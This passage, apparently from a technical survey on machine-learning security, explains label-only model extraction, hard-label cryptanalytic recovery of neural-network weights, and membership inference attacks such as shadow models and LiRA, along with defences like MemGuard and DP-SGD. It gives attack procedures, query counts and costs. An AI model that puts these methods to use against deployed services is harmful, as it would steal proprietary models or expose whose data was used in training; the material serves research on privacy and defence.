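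Each additional query halves the remaining error in a boundary point's location, so greater precision requires few extra queries. In one experiment in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, locating boundary points 100 times more precisely took only 14 per cent more queries and reduced the largest error in the recovered parameters by a factor of about 160.

The distance of 1.25 is only an upper limit on the boundary distance, because the nearest boundary point may lie in another direction. To find a shorter path, the attacker needs the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attacker can measure the normal by starting just off the boundary and searching along each coordinate in turn. From (1, 0), the label changes after 0.25 along $a$ and after 0.333 along $b$. The reciprocals of these distances, 4 and 3, give the normal, which is (0.8, 0.6) when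 scaled to length 1. Because this boundary is flat, its distance from the photograph is $1.25 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 1$, the same as the distance calculated earlier from the probabilities.

This method takes one binary search per coordinate, which is expensive for images. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, uses a rougher method, a label-only version of estimating a gradient from random noise. The attacker adds $Q$ random noise patterns $u_1, \dots, u_Q$, one at a time, to a boundary point and computes

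$$\hat v = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_q u_q,$$

where $s_q$ is 1 if the noisy point has the label of the class across the boundary and −1 otherwise. This average tends to point along the normal.

If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi n/(2Q)}}$$

for an input with $n$ coordinates. Wang used 200 probes. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, that gives a cosine of only 0.20, or an error of about 78 degrees. With 20,000 probes, the cosine would be 0.90.

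A poor estimate can still be useful because the attacker repeats the process. They step a little way from the boundary point in the estimated direction, into the other class, then run a binary search between the original input and the new point. This usually finds a closer boundary point. In the example, with the exact normal and steps of 0.2, the distance falls from 1.25 to 1.18, then to 1.13, and reaches 1.01 after ten rounds. HopSkipJump, a method for fooling classifiers that return only labels, repeats the same steps of searching, probing and moving.

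The walk may end at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall, so the measured distance is still an upper limit on the true one. Starting from several images and keeping the shortest distance makes a large error less likely. Attackers can use these distances for membership inference as well as for copying the model.

### Linear classifiers

In 2005, Lowd and Meek published an attack on linear classifiers that needs only labels. It uses line searches to find points on the boundary and calculates the weights from them. Take the two-class model with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, which an attacker could recover from three probabilities. Line searches from (0, 0) along the two axes find that the label changes at (−0.25, 0) and (0, 0.5). The log-odds $w \cdot x + b$ must be zero at both points, so $w_1 = 4b$ and $w_2 = -2b$.

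The label at (0, 0) shows that $b$ is positive, but no label can show how large it is. The attacker can simply set $b = 1$, which gives $w = (4, -2)$. The distance from (3, 1) to the boundary is then

$$\frac{4 \times 3 - 2 \times 1 + 1}{\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2}} = \frac{11}{4.47} = 2.46,$$

exactly as it was with the true parameters. Withholding this model's probabilities therefore hides its confidence, but not the position of its boundary or any input's distance from it.

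In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the Lowd–Meek attack, which uses only labels, took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. With probabilities, an attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Using only labels therefore took about 50 times as many queries, as if each query had been replaced by a search of 50. At Google's minimum price at the time, the average attack would have cost about 1 dollar instead of 2 cents.

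An attacker willing to accept a few errors could use fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues also trained copies on labels, repeatedly querying the inputs for which the current copy's predictions were least certain. With 827 queries on average, these copies matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs. This approach worked about as well when the service converted categories, such as a person's occupation, into numbers. Line searches fail in that case because the attacker can't change a category gradually.

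The Lowd–Meek attack doesn't work on models with more than two classes, so Tramèr and colleagues trained copies of those too. With 100 queries per parameter, the copies matched their targets on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the handwritten-digit model, about 100 times as many as their equation-solving attack used. The log-ratio method would need only 65 queries for the digit model, so copying it from labels alone could take 1,000 times as many.

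Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries to copy small neural networks, again 100 per parameter. The copies agreed with their targets on 99.2 per cent of test records and 98.2 per cent of random inputs. Searching for boundary points worked little better than querying at random, and they doubted that attacking with even more queries would be cheaper than paying for the service.

### Turning distances back into soft labels

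An attacker who trains a copy on labels lacks the information that soft labels provide about the other classes. Wang's method builds a substitute from boundary distances, which reverses the usual calculation from probabilities to distances. For an image that the target assigns to class $m$, let $r_n$ be the measured distance to the region of class $n$, and let $S = \sum_{i \ne m} 1/r_i$. The method assigns each class a score,

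$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2} \quad \text{for } n \ne m, \qquad a_m = \frac{S}{S^2} = \frac{1}{S},$$

and applies softmax to the scores. Classes with nearer boundaries get higher probabilities. If all the distances double, the scores double as well, and the soft label becomes more confident.

In the linear example, the photograph is at distance 1 from the ship region and 2.24 from the dog region. The scores are 0.691 for cat, 0.214 for dog and 0.477 for ship. At Wang's temperature of 0.3, the soft label is (0.590, 0.120, 0.290), while the target's probabilities are (0.721, 0.265, 0.013). Ship comes second in the soft label because its boundary is closer than dog's, even though the target gives it a probability of only 0.013. Labels don't reveal how fast the logits change, so no formula based on distances alone can reliably recover the probabilities. With two classes, Wang's formula provides no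 information, because both scores equal $r$ and the soft label is always (0.5, 0.5).

Wang tested the method on datasets with at least ten classes. Each copy was smaller than its target, with half as many convolutional filters on the first two datasets. The copies trained on the targets' own training images with their correct labels, and all but one copy in each column of the table also learned from soft labels. The table shows test accuracy.

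| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 91.63% | 79.30% | 95.07% |
| Copy, correct labels only | 90.21% | 77.28% | 92.18% |
| Copy, with the target's probabilities | 90.82% | 77.81% | 94.05% |
| Copy, with distances from binary search | 90.68% | 77.92% | 93.30% |
| Copy, with distances from the boundary walk | 91.45% | 78.30% | 93.77% |

Soft labels based on the boundary walk produced better copies than the target's own probabilities on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on the flower photographs. Wang suggests that distances may sometimes carry more information than softmax outputs. This is plausible for an overconfident target, whose probabilities for its own training images are almost hard labels. But the differences are less than 1 percentage point. For the walk, Wang also reported the best test accuracy among several query budgets, which gives the method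 a small advantage.

Much of the benefit may come from knowing which classes resemble each other. Wang also built soft labels without any queries, by taking a sample of training images from each class and measuring the distance from each image to the nearest sampled image in every other class. Accuracies on the three datasets were 90.86, 77.66 and 93.18 per cent, all higher than with correct labels alone. Soft labels built from random distances made the copies slightly worse.

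The binary search took about 100 queries and the full walk between 1,000 and 20,000. Even if these figures cover all the classes for one image, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require 5 million queries for the search and at least 50 million for the walk. At Google's former price, the search would cost $2,500 and the walk at least $25,000. If the service returned probabilities, the attacker would need only 50,000 queries, costing $25, to get soft labels for the same images.

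Wang also tested an attacker with no training images. This attacker starts from random noise and moves each image away from the nearest boundary, on the theory that training images lie farther from boundaries than noise does. Copies trained on the resulting images reached 96.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST but only 59.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 using the unaltered noise.

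An attacker with suitable data may be able to make an accurate copy without measuring any distances to the decision boundary. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. The attacker has unlabelled data from the same source as the target's training data and can use it to build the copy's feature extractor without querying the target. They then sort the nodes into clusters, query one typical node from each, and train the copy's final layers on the labels. With 100 labels, a copy reached 91 per cent accuracy on one dataset, where an earlier method had needed about 5,000 queries and more detailed outputs.

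### Recovering weights from bends in the boundary

These copies only approximate their targets. The researchers who developed cryptanalytic attacks on raw outputs considered label-only access a defence, but since 2024, other attacks have used the shape of the decision boundary to recover weights from labels.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of the input space, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. The boundary can bend where a hidden neuron switches on or off. Take the earlier network with two hidden neurons,

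$$f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 5),$$

and suppose the service answers "yes" if the output exceeds 5.5 and "no" otherwise. Where the first neuron is off, the boundary near (0.5, 0) is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$, with normal (1, 1). Where the neuron is on, it is $7x_1 - 2x_2 = 3.5$, with normal (7, −2). The lines meet at (0.5, 0), the critical point that the attack on raw outputs found. Subtracting the normals gives (6, −3), which is again the first neuron's weights multiplied by 3.

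With only labels, the attacker can't do this subtraction, because they can measure the direction of each normal but not its length. They know only that the weight vector lies in the plane that contains both normals. Another bend caused by the same neuron gives a second plane, and the weight vector lies where the two planes intersect. With many input coordinates, planes from different neurons almost never share a direction, so the attacker can also group the bends by neuron by checking which planes do. After recovering one layer, they can apply the same method to the next.

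*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* presented the first such attack in 2024. It tried combinations of boundary points until one produced a copy that matched the target, which takes a number of steps on the order of

$$n \, 2^{\,n^2 + n + k}$$

for $n$ hidden neurons in $k$ layers. Increasing a single hidden layer from four neurons to eight raises this from about $2^{23}$ to $2^{76}$. The tests therefore used at most four hidden neurons. Some of these networks still had 100,000 parameters, because their inputs had tens of thousands of coordinates.

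Later in 2024, Carlini and colleagues published an attack that avoids this search by grouping the bends. As with raw outputs, the attacker still has to find the sign of each neuron's weights. From a bend caused by that neuron, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. This usually happens sooner on the side where the first neuron is on, because its output changes there and affects the later layers. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker repeats it at many bends and takes the majority result. If each comparison is right 55 per cent of the time, reaching 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,000 bends.

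Carlini and colleagues reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 832 hidden neurons and classified only 52 per cent of test images correctly. But their program used the target's weights to calculate the boundary normals and skipped the grouping, which would have taken weeks. They also assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. The experiment supported the individual steps of the attack but did not show that an outsider could carry out all of them through queries.

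### The dispute over polynomial time

Carlini and colleagues argued that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenges an assumption behind this claim: that the attacker can find bends for every neuron. A neuron that stays on for every input the attacker tries never causes a visible bend. Omitting a neuron that is always off does no harm because it has no effect on the output, but a neuron that is always on affects the next layer, so omitting it causes errors when the attacker recovers that layer.

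Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and fed them random inputs. In each layer, they recorded how often the least active neuron was on and how often the most active neuron was off. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to how often it changed state between two random inputs. A neuron that is off for a fraction $p$ of inputs changes state with probability $2p(1-p)$, so one that is off for one input in a million changes state in about one pair in 500,000.

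They conclude that the number of queries the attack needs can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The evidence comes from particular trained networks, so it doesn't prove that every deep network has such neurons. It also doesn't contradict the polynomial-time argument for networks whose neurons all switch often enough.

Ito and colleagues propose cross-layer extraction to get around this problem. A neuron that is always on acts as a purely linear step, so the attacker can recover its combined effect with the next layer from the bends that the next layer's neurons cause. If the neuron does sometimes switch off, the copy is wrong only for those inputs, which almost never occur.

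### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, the same three researchers demonstrated a complete attack on trained networks in which every step uses only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* replaces the walks that determine signs with a comparison of directions. A neuron's weights contribute to the boundary's normal only where the neuron is on. In the small example, the first neuron's direction, (2, −1), has a cosine of 0.98 with the normal (7, −2) and 0.32 with the normal (1, 1). This suggests that the neuron is on where the normal is (7, −2).

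In larger networks, the method corrects for the other neurons' weights and combines evidence from about 50 bends. The attacker has usually collected these already, so this step usually needs no extra queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in the second to fifth layers. The earlier method got 337 right using the same bends, even with access to the network's weights.

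*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faster ways to group bends. Carlini and colleagues' attack runs a large matrix decomposition for every pair of bends. One new method instead checks whether the four normals from two bends span only three dimensions, which means the two planes share a direction. Another estimates a weight direction from each bend and compares the estimates directly. It grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, while the older method would take an estimated 847 hours.

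Chen and colleagues also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so an attacker can recover those weights by combining bends from different positions. The table compares the label-only attacks.

| Target | Queries | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One or two hidden layers, at most 4 neurons in total | 160,000 to 107 million | All parameters, up to scale |
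| Four hidden layers of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion for the third layer | Two layers and 26 neurons of the third, without signs |
| LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | The two convolutional layers |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | All neurons except those almost always off |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | All neurons except those almost always off |

The copies in the last two rows gave the same label as their targets on 98.5 to 100 per cent of inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figures do not directly measure how often the copies would match their targets on real images.

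### How far these attacks are from deployed models

The networks with six hidden layers of 16 neurons have only about 14,000 parameters. At Google's former minimum price, 106 billion queries would cost about 53 million dollars, while anyone could train the same kind of digit or clothing classifier in minutes from public data. With raw outputs, an attacker could extract a network with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries.

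Collecting the bends accounts for nearly all the queries. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, because the attacker must measure the boundary's normal on both sides of the bend by searching along each of the 784 input coordinates. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 192 times as many coordinates. If the number of queries per bend grew in proportion, one bend would take about 51 million. The attack on the six-layer networks used 400,000 bends.

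An unknown architecture is less of an obstacle, because Liu and colleagues' method for convolutional networks works with either labels or raw outputs. Each convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weight vector is zero everywhere else. The positions of the non-zero weights reveal the size and spacing of the patches.

But like the attacks on raw outputs, these attacks assume high-precision arithmetic and unrestricted inputs. An ordinary image file allows only 256 values for each colour of a pixel, so a binary search along one coordinate would run out of values after eight queries, long before it reached the precision needed to recover the weights.

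## Inferring training-set membership from confidence and distance

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set, takes a few thousand labels or a single probability vector, while recovering a deep network's weights from labels can take billions of queries. It works because training tends to enlarge the logit gaps of the examples it uses and push the decision boundary away from them.

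### Why training examples have larger gaps

Take a two-class logistic model with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and suppose it gives an example $x$ from the first class the probability $p$. A training step of size $\eta$ on this example adds $\eta(1-p)x$ to $w$ and $\eta(1-p)$ to $b$. The step changes the log-odds of any input $x'$ by

$$\eta(1-p)(x\cdot x' + 1).$$

A training step on $x$ raises the log-odds of $x$ more than those of any other input of the same length. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, a step on (3, 4) raises its own log-odds by 1.3 and those of (5, 0) by 0.8. Non-members gain only from steps on similar examples, while members also gain from steps on themselves, which recur in every pass through the data.

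Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, checked whether members also lie farther from the boundary in deep networks. They trained 24 image classifiers, six on each of four datasets. In one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier (it did much better on its training data than on new images), the average measured distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. They also computed a lower limit on each image's distance, which was higher on average for members in 23 of the 24 classifiers, though often only slightly.

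### Shadow models

An attacker who sees one probability vector doesn't know what the target model's outputs for its training records usually look like. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to behave like the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can label each of its outputs "in" or "out". They then train a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart, and apply it to the target's output for the record in question.

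Shokri and colleagues tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Each record showed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the models sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The researchers didn't know what kind of model either service used, so they trained their shadow models on the same service as the model they were attacking. Half the records they tested had been in the training set, and the attack flagged almost all of these members. For the median class, 94 per cent of the records it flagged on Google's model were members, as were 74 per cent of those it flagged on Amazon's default model.

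An attacker without real shopping records can make artificial ones by starting with a random record, changing some features, and keeping the changes that raise the target model's probability for a chosen class. This took 156 queries per artificial record. With shadow models trained on these records, about 90 per cent of the records the attack flagged as members of the target's training set were still members, but the attack found only 53 per cent of all members.

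Precision, the share of flagged records that are members, rose from 50.5 per cent for a Google model with two classes to 93.5 per cent for one with 100. Shokri and colleagues suggest that more classes give the attacker more signals. But the gap between training and test accuracy also grew, from 1.5 to 34 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The accuracy gap doesn't fully explain the leakage either, because Google's model leaked more than Amazon's default model despite having a smaller gap.

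Later attacks were simpler. Salem and colleagues, in *ML-Leaks* (2018), replaced the many shadow models with one. Yeom and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), classified an example as a member if the target's loss on it, $-\log p_y$, was below a threshold, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. This came close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack. Song and colleagues report in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that a threshold on confidence does nearly as well as a neural network trained on shadow models.

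### How a threshold confuses members with easy examples

A clear photograph of a ship can get a high probability whether or not the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92 per cent test accuracy. Guessing membership from a loss threshold was right for 60 per cent of a balanced set of members and non-members. But only 48 per cent of the images in the lowest 1 per cent of losses were members, while all of those in the highest 1 per cent were non-members. A high loss is therefore good evidence that an image was not in the training set, but a very low loss is almost no evidence either way.

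Average accuracy hides this failure. It can also hide a serious leak, because an attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest is right only 50.05 per cent of the time. Carlini and colleagues instead fix a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags) and report the true-positive rate (the share of members it finds). At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the loss-threshold attack found essentially no members.

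### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues compares the target's answer for an example with the answers that other models give for the same example. Its statistic is the log-odds of the correct class,

$$\phi = \log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} = z_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}.$$

The last term is a smooth version of the largest competing logit. For the cat photograph with logits (4, 3, 0), $\phi$ is 0.95, close to the top-two gap of 1. If the model's label is correct, $\phi$ is at most $\log(K-1)$ below the top-two gap. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack worked about equally well when they replaced $\phi$ with the difference between the correct logit and the largest competing logit.

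The attack uses log-odds because, for a given example, their values across many separately trained models roughly follow a bell curve, while probabilities and losses do not. Computing log-odds requires $1 - p_y$. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, adding up the other probabilities gives this value more accurately than subtracting $p_y$ from 1, so the attacker benefits from having the full probability vector.

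The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of their data, so that about half include the example and half do not. They fit one bell curve to the log-odds from each half, query the target, and divide the height of the "in" curve at the observed value by the height of the "out" curve. Suppose the reference models give these results for two images:

| | Models trained without it: mean, spread | Models trained with it: mean, spread | Target's log-odds | Target's probability | Likelihood ratio |
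|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy image | 7, 1 | 8, 1 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Hard image | 1, 2 | 5, 1 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 8.2 |

For the hard image, the "in" curve has a relative height of $e^{-0.5^2/2} = 0.88$, and the "out" curve has a relative height of $\tfrac12 e^{-(3.5/2)^2/2} = 0.11$, where the factor of one half reflects its wider spread. A plain threshold would flag the easy image first because the target is more confident about it. LiRA instead classifies the easy image as probably not in the training set and the hard one as probably in it.

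The table gives results for models trained on half of each dataset, with 256 reference models where the attack needed them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models with one attack model per class | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| Separate loss threshold for each example | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
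| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

Much of LiRA's advantage comes from treating each example separately. Using log-odds and bell curves raised the CIFAR-10 result from 1.7 to 5.6 per cent, and querying 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each image raised it to 8.4 per cent. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 would take about 26 hours on one machine. The attacker can reuse these models for every image, and using more than 64 helped little. The attack worked just as well when the attacker's data did not overlap with the target's training set, provided both came from the same source.

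Some members can face a much higher risk than an overall rate of 8.4 per cent suggests. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure the risk for each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, its version of LiRA found about 4 per cent of members across the whole dataset, but succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on the most vulnerable image. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A model that hasn't trained on such an image is unlikely to give its label a high probability, so including it in training makes a large difference.

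### Membership from labels alone

If a service returns only labels, an attacker who knows the correct answer can still call every misclassified example a non-member. This is the gap attack. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

An attack that only checks whether the predicted label is correct cannot separate members from non-members that the model classifies correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, separated them by measuring each example's distance to the decision boundary with HopSkipJump, a label-only search that walks along the boundary. They gave misclassified examples a distance of zero and used a shadow model to choose the distance above which an example counts as a member. They expected distance to track confidence in deep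 networks roughly as it does in two-class linear models.

Random noise gives a cheaper estimate. If the boundary is flat and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the share of noisy copies that change label is

$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $d$ is the boundary distance and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 2.3 per cent of copies change label when $\sigma = 0.5$, the distance is about 1. Ye and colleagues use the same formula to estimate confidence scores from labels. For records made up of yes-or-no features, Choquette-Choo and colleagues flipped features at random and counted how often the label survived.

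The attacks were compared on the same kinds of data that Shokri and colleagues had used. The label-only attack measured boundary distance for the two image datasets and resistance to noise for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Full probability vector | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
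| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Visited locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census incomes | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The labels revealed nearly as much about membership as the probability vectors, but the attacks needed many more queries. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the full-vector attack. Those queries cost about 25 cents per image at one provider's prices. The noise attack on the non-image datasets used 10,000 queries. With fewer than 300 queries on CIFAR-10, the noise attack worked better than the boundary attack.

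Adding shifted copies of each image to a small CIFAR-10 training set raised test accuracy from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent and made the attack that uses the full probability vector less accurate. But an attack that queried the shifted copies and checked whether the model still labelled them correctly became more accurate, because the model had learned those copies too.

Li and Zhang used boundary distances to infer membership without any shadow data. They set a threshold by measuring the distances of random-noise images, which they could safely treat as non-members. On their most exposed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, 131 queries per image gave AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.93, and results levelled off after about 2,500 queries.

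The second attack is a form of model extraction. The attacker labels their own images with the target model, trains a copy on them, and infers that an image was in the target's training set if the copy's loss on it is below a threshold. Although the copy never trained on the target's training images, its loss tended to be lower on them than on other images. On one CIFAR-10 model, this attack reached an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.815 for the gap attack. The attacker never has to send the target the image they are testing, so the owner cannot detect the attack by looking for that image.

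Most of these models were badly overfitted. The gap attack's accuracy of 83.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 implies, by the attack's formula, that the target model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on others. Both studies also mainly reported average measures. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can identify members at very low false-positive rates.

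### Hiding or distorting the scores

Shokri and colleagues were the first to test reduced outputs, in the same work that introduced the shadow-model attack. They trained neural networks on the purchase and hospital records, both with 100 classes, and tried four defences: cutting the output vector to its highest entries, rounding it, raising the softmax temperature, and penalising large weights during training. The table gives the model's test accuracy and the attack's accuracy, precision and recall (the share of members it finds), all in per cent.

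| Defence | Purchases: model | Purchases: attack | Purchases: precision / recall | Hospital: model | Hospital: attack | Hospital: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 92 | 87 / 100 | 55 | 83 | 77 / 95 |
| Top 3 scores | 66 | 92 | 87 / 99 | 55 | 83 | 77 / 95 |
| Top score | 66 | 89 | 83 / 100 | 55 | 82 | 76 / 95 |
| Label only | 66 | 66 | 60 / 99 | 55 | 73 | 67 / 93 |
| Rounding to 3 decimals | 66 | 92 | 87 / 99 | 55 | 83 | 77 / 95 |
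| Rounding to 1 decimal | 66 | 89 | 83 / 100 | 55 | 81 | 75 / 96 |
| Temperature 5 | 66 | 88 | 86 / 93 | 55 | 79 | 77 / 83 |
| Temperature 20 | 66 | 84 | 83 / 86 | 55 | 76 | 76 / 76 |
| Weight penalty 0.0001 | 68 | 87 | 81 / 96 | 56 | 80 | 74 / 92 |
| Weight penalty 0.0005 | – | – | – | 57 | 73 | 69 / 86 |
| Weight penalty 0.001 | 72 | 77 | 73 / 86 | 56 | 66 | 64 / 73 |
| Weight penalty 0.005 | – | – | – | 35 | 52 | 52 / 53 |
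| Weight penalty 0.01 | 63 | 53 | 54 / 52 | – | – | – |

Keeping only the top score reduced the attack's performance by at most 3 points. This is consistent with the log-odds statistic, which needs only the probability of the correct class. That probability is the top score whenever the model is right. Rounding scores to one decimal place also had little effect, probably because 1.0 can still be distinguished from 0.7. Raising the temperature weakened the attack more, though an attacker who knows the temperature can reverse the change.

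The label-only attack in the table queried each record just once, which makes returning only the label look like the best of the output defences. If the models classified all their training records correctly, the gap attack would be right 67 per cent of the time for purchases and 72.5 per cent for hospital stays, almost exactly the accuracies in the table. With repeated queries, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reached 87.4 and 80.3 per cent on the same two kinds of records.

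MemGuard, which Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) presented in *MemGuard*, adds noise designed to mislead the attacker's classifier. The owner trains their own membership classifier and, for each query, looks for a change to the probability vector that brings this classifier's output close to 0.5. The change must leave the label alone, and the result must still be a valid probability vector. The owner then applies the change with probability

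$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{D},\, 1\right),$$

where $D$ is the total absolute change to the probabilities and $\epsilon$ is the average change the owner will accept. If the change didn't bring the classifier closer to 0.5, the owner would leave the vector as it was. With $D = 1.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.8$, half of the queries would get altered answers. A repeated query always gets the same answer. Otherwise, the attacker could collect both versions and use their frequencies to work out which was genuine.

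Without the MemGuard defence, the attacks that Jia and colleagues tested on location records were right 65 to 81 per cent of the time. MemGuard reduced all of them to guessing by changing the scores in each vector by a total of about 0.8 on average. This is a large distortion, equivalent to moving 40 per cent of the probability from some classes to others. Two of the attacks were adapted to MemGuard but still relied on the scores. One trained its classifier on altered vectors, and the other rounded the scores.

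An attacker can ignore the scores and use the label, which MemGuard never changes. In the same study, the target model for hospital records correctly classified 99.98 per cent of its training records and 51.59 per cent of other records. The gap attack would therefore be right about 74.2 per cent of the time with or without MemGuard, slightly more often than the best attack that Jia and colleagues ran on the undefended model. In tests by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, MemGuard cut the full-vector attack to 50 per cent on MNIST and all four non-image datasets but left the label-only results unchanged. Li and Zhang found the same on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC of a score-based attack fell from 0.87 to 0.52 while the boundary attack stayed at 0.87.

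Choquette-Choo and colleagues call such defences confidence masking. They suggest using the gap attack as a simple check. If a score-based attack on a defended model does much worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably hiding the membership signal rather than removing it.

### Changing how the model learns

A defence applied during training can reduce the signal in both labels and probabilities. For the purchase model in the table, a moderate weight penalty raised the model's accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent and lowered the attack's from 92 to 77 per cent. Only stronger penalties brought the attack's accuracy close to that of random guessing, and the largest penalty reduced the hospital model's accuracy from 55 to 35 per cent.

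Differential privacy gives a guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one record change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one in MemGuard.) In this strict form, it limits every membership attack to

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\epsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Under differential privacy with $\epsilon = 1$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can find at most 0.27 per cent of members. With $\epsilon = 8$, the factor $e^\epsilon$ is about 3,000, so the limit at that rate is above 100 per cent and gives no useful protection. The usual way to train with differential privacy, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on a training step and adds random noise. This limits how much training on an example changes the model's output for that example, which is what the attacks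 detect.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only DP-SGD and very strong weight penalties consistently reduced the leak in models trained from scratch, and both made the models noticeably less accurate. DP-SGD matched the accuracy of undefended models only when $\epsilon$ exceeded 100, which makes its privacy guarantee mostly meaningless. Starting from a model trained on other data and fine-tuning it with DP-SGD gave the best compromise between privacy and accuracy. According to Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD currently needs $\epsilon$ above $10^8$ to exceed 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data.

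DP-SGD can still protect training data even when its formal privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. Aerni and colleagues compared it with five defences that offer no guarantee, including one that replaces the confidence scores with random ones in the same order. All the models had at least 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adapted the LiRA attack to each defence and tested it on examples chosen to be as vulnerable as the most exposed training images. This revealed about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation. A carefully tuned DP-SGD model protected these examples better than any of the five other defences. Adding noise and limiting each example's influence evidently protect against known attacks better than the worst-case guarantee implies.

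### Better-trained models and language models

Recent work suggests that ordinary good training already removes much of the average signal. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated LiRA with 256 reference models on classifiers trained in three ways. The first copied the original setup. The second added more varied image alterations and stronger regularisation, and the third also started from a network trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the target's test accuracy, followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

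| Dataset | Original training | Stronger regularisation | Also pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% / 10.3% | 94.1% / 2.7% | 97.0% / 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.3% / 15.8% | 68.2% / 3.1% | 83.6% / 2.4% |

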